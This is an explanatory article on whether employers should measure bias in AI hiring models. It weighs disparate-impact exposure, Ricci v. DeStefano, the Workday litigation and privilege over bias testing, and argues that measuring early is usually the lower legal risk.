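Lawyers disagree about whether companies should measure bias. Those against it argue that a table showing a gap can end up in front of a jury, where it could help an applicant through the first step of a disparate-impact case and would show that the company knew about the gap. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the June opinion has made the choice harder because federal officials now object to the attention to race that such testing involves.

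Acting on a measurement of bias can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. The city could have discarded the exam only if it had strong evidence that keeping the exam would have made the city liable for disparate impact. Comparing versions of a model before using any of them to assess applications is therefore safer than cancelling results afterwards.

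Knowing about a gap carries less legal risk than many companies fear. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, relying on an appeals court ruling that a company does not discriminate intentionally merely by knowing that a policy has unequal effects. Knowledge matters more under some state laws. Under California law, for example, a plaintiff who claims that a vendor aided an employer's discrimination must prove that the vendor knew about it.

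Some companies have lawyers run the tests, as law firms advise, to get the benefits of testing without the risk. This worked for Workday in May, even though the company tells the public that it tests its products. Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court did not oblige Workday to disclose them. In June, a spokesperson told Reuters that Workday tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". Applicants and customers cannot see the results behind that assurance.

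Courts generally don't let a company rely on a test in its defence while withholding the details, so Workday may have to choose between keeping its results private and using them to show that its software is fair. The privilege rested on Workday's statement that the tests served legal advice and not business purposes. Engineers need test results to fix a model, but the more a company uses them for that, the weaker its claim to withhold them from a plaintiff. A company can run separate tests for its lawyers and its engineers, but it should expect to disclose the engineers' tests.

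The reason to measure bias is that the harm grows the longer it goes undetected. If 500 people from group B apply each month, the model that recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B rejects about 100 more of them a month than it would at group A's rate. An employer that checks every quarter would find the gap after about 300 of these extra rejections. An employer that learns of it from a lawsuit covering six years, the period of the proposed Workday classes, could face claims over 7,200.

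A plaintiff can still bring selection rates by group into court when the employer never measured them. The employer still has its application records, and the plaintiff's expert may be able to infer race from names and estimate age from graduation dates. The employer would then see the rates for the first time in the plaintiff's report, with no study of job performance to answer it and no record of having tried an alternative. Measuring early is therefore probably the lower legal risk for a company that is prepared to change its model. Testing is riskier for a company that would keep the model whatever the result, because it would create evidence of a gap that the company then left in place.
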